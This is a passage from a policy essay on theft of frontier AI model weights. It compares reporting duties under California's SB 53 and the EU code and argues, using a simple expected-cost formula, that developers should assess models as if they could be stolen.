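SB 53's injury condition is a serious gap. If a spy agency copied a frontier model and used it to read another government's messages, the theft might never injure anyone, and the developer wouldn't have to report it under that part of the law. The developer must also report a theft that leads to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but by then the report would come much too late to give defenders time to prepare. The EU code requires developers to report a theft even if it causes no further harm.

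Both deadlines start when the company finds out, so neither helps with a theft that nobody notices. The reports also go to officials, not to the public. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It is hard to say when a model theft would count as resolved, since the thief may keep the copy for years.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code explicitly requires a plan for dealing with a copy that the developer can't get back. SB 53 requires the largest developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish how they protect unreleased weights and respond to serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop and describe their response in any incident report. These duties could lead a company to write such a plan, but it could probably comply without one.

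The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much the same gap. All three companies promise stronger security as their models become more capable, but the frameworks don't appear to cover what they would do if their weights were stolen or leaked. A useful plan would specify beforehand whom to warn first, who could give more defenders access to the model, and how to protect the next checkpoint, so that the company could act within hours.

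### Judging a model as if it will be stolen

Developers mostly decide whether a model is safe shortly before release, with all its safeguards in place. Some of the strongest arguments about theft suggest that a developer should ask earlier, before training a model or at least before storing a finished one, whether it could accept someone else having the weights without any outside safeguards.

The two tests can give opposite results, because a release test would count classifiers like Fable 5's and a theft test would not. A release test would also leave out a private model like Anthropic's Model 2, which a thief could still steal.

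Some protections are only available early. A developer can add a classifier to a finished model in an afternoon, but to filter the model's training data it would have to train the model again. The developer can also decide in advance how many copies to keep, which machines will hold them, and when to delete old checkpoints.

The main objection to assuming that every model will be stolen is that developers would give up useful models and lose time. They might never train a model that could help with vaccine research, since much of the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen. A company that waited for better security could lose months to a less careful rival, and the world might end up with an equally dangerous model anyway. It is also hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

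These are good objections to treating theft as certain, but weaker ones to giving it a realistic probability. Let *q* be the chance of theft, *D* the damage a stolen copy would do, *r* the share of that damage a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Leaving aside its other benefits, the precaution is worth taking if:

*q* × *r* × *D* > *C*

Suppose the chance of theft is 5% and a precaution would prevent a fifth of the damage (both figures are invented). Filtering that adds 1% to a $500 million training run costs $5 million, so it pays for itself if a stolen copy would do more than $500 million of damage. A delay that costs the company $1 billion pays for itself only if the damage would exceed $100 billion. The cost objection is therefore strong against long delays for ordinary models, but weak against cheap precautions for models that might help someone start a pandemic.

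Developers may also be able to reduce the loss of useful knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can remove that part later. The developer could then serve the reduced model to the public and keep the complete one on a few heavily guarded machines for trusted users. A thief who broke into the public service would get only the reduced model. The complete model would still need protection, but far fewer people and machines would have access to it.

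This would be harder to do for hacking. If Anthropic had removed hacking ability from the Mythos preview, the model probably wouldn't have found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so defenders would have lost a useful tool as well as any thief. For a model like that, a developer that took theft seriously would have to choose between much better security and starting training later.
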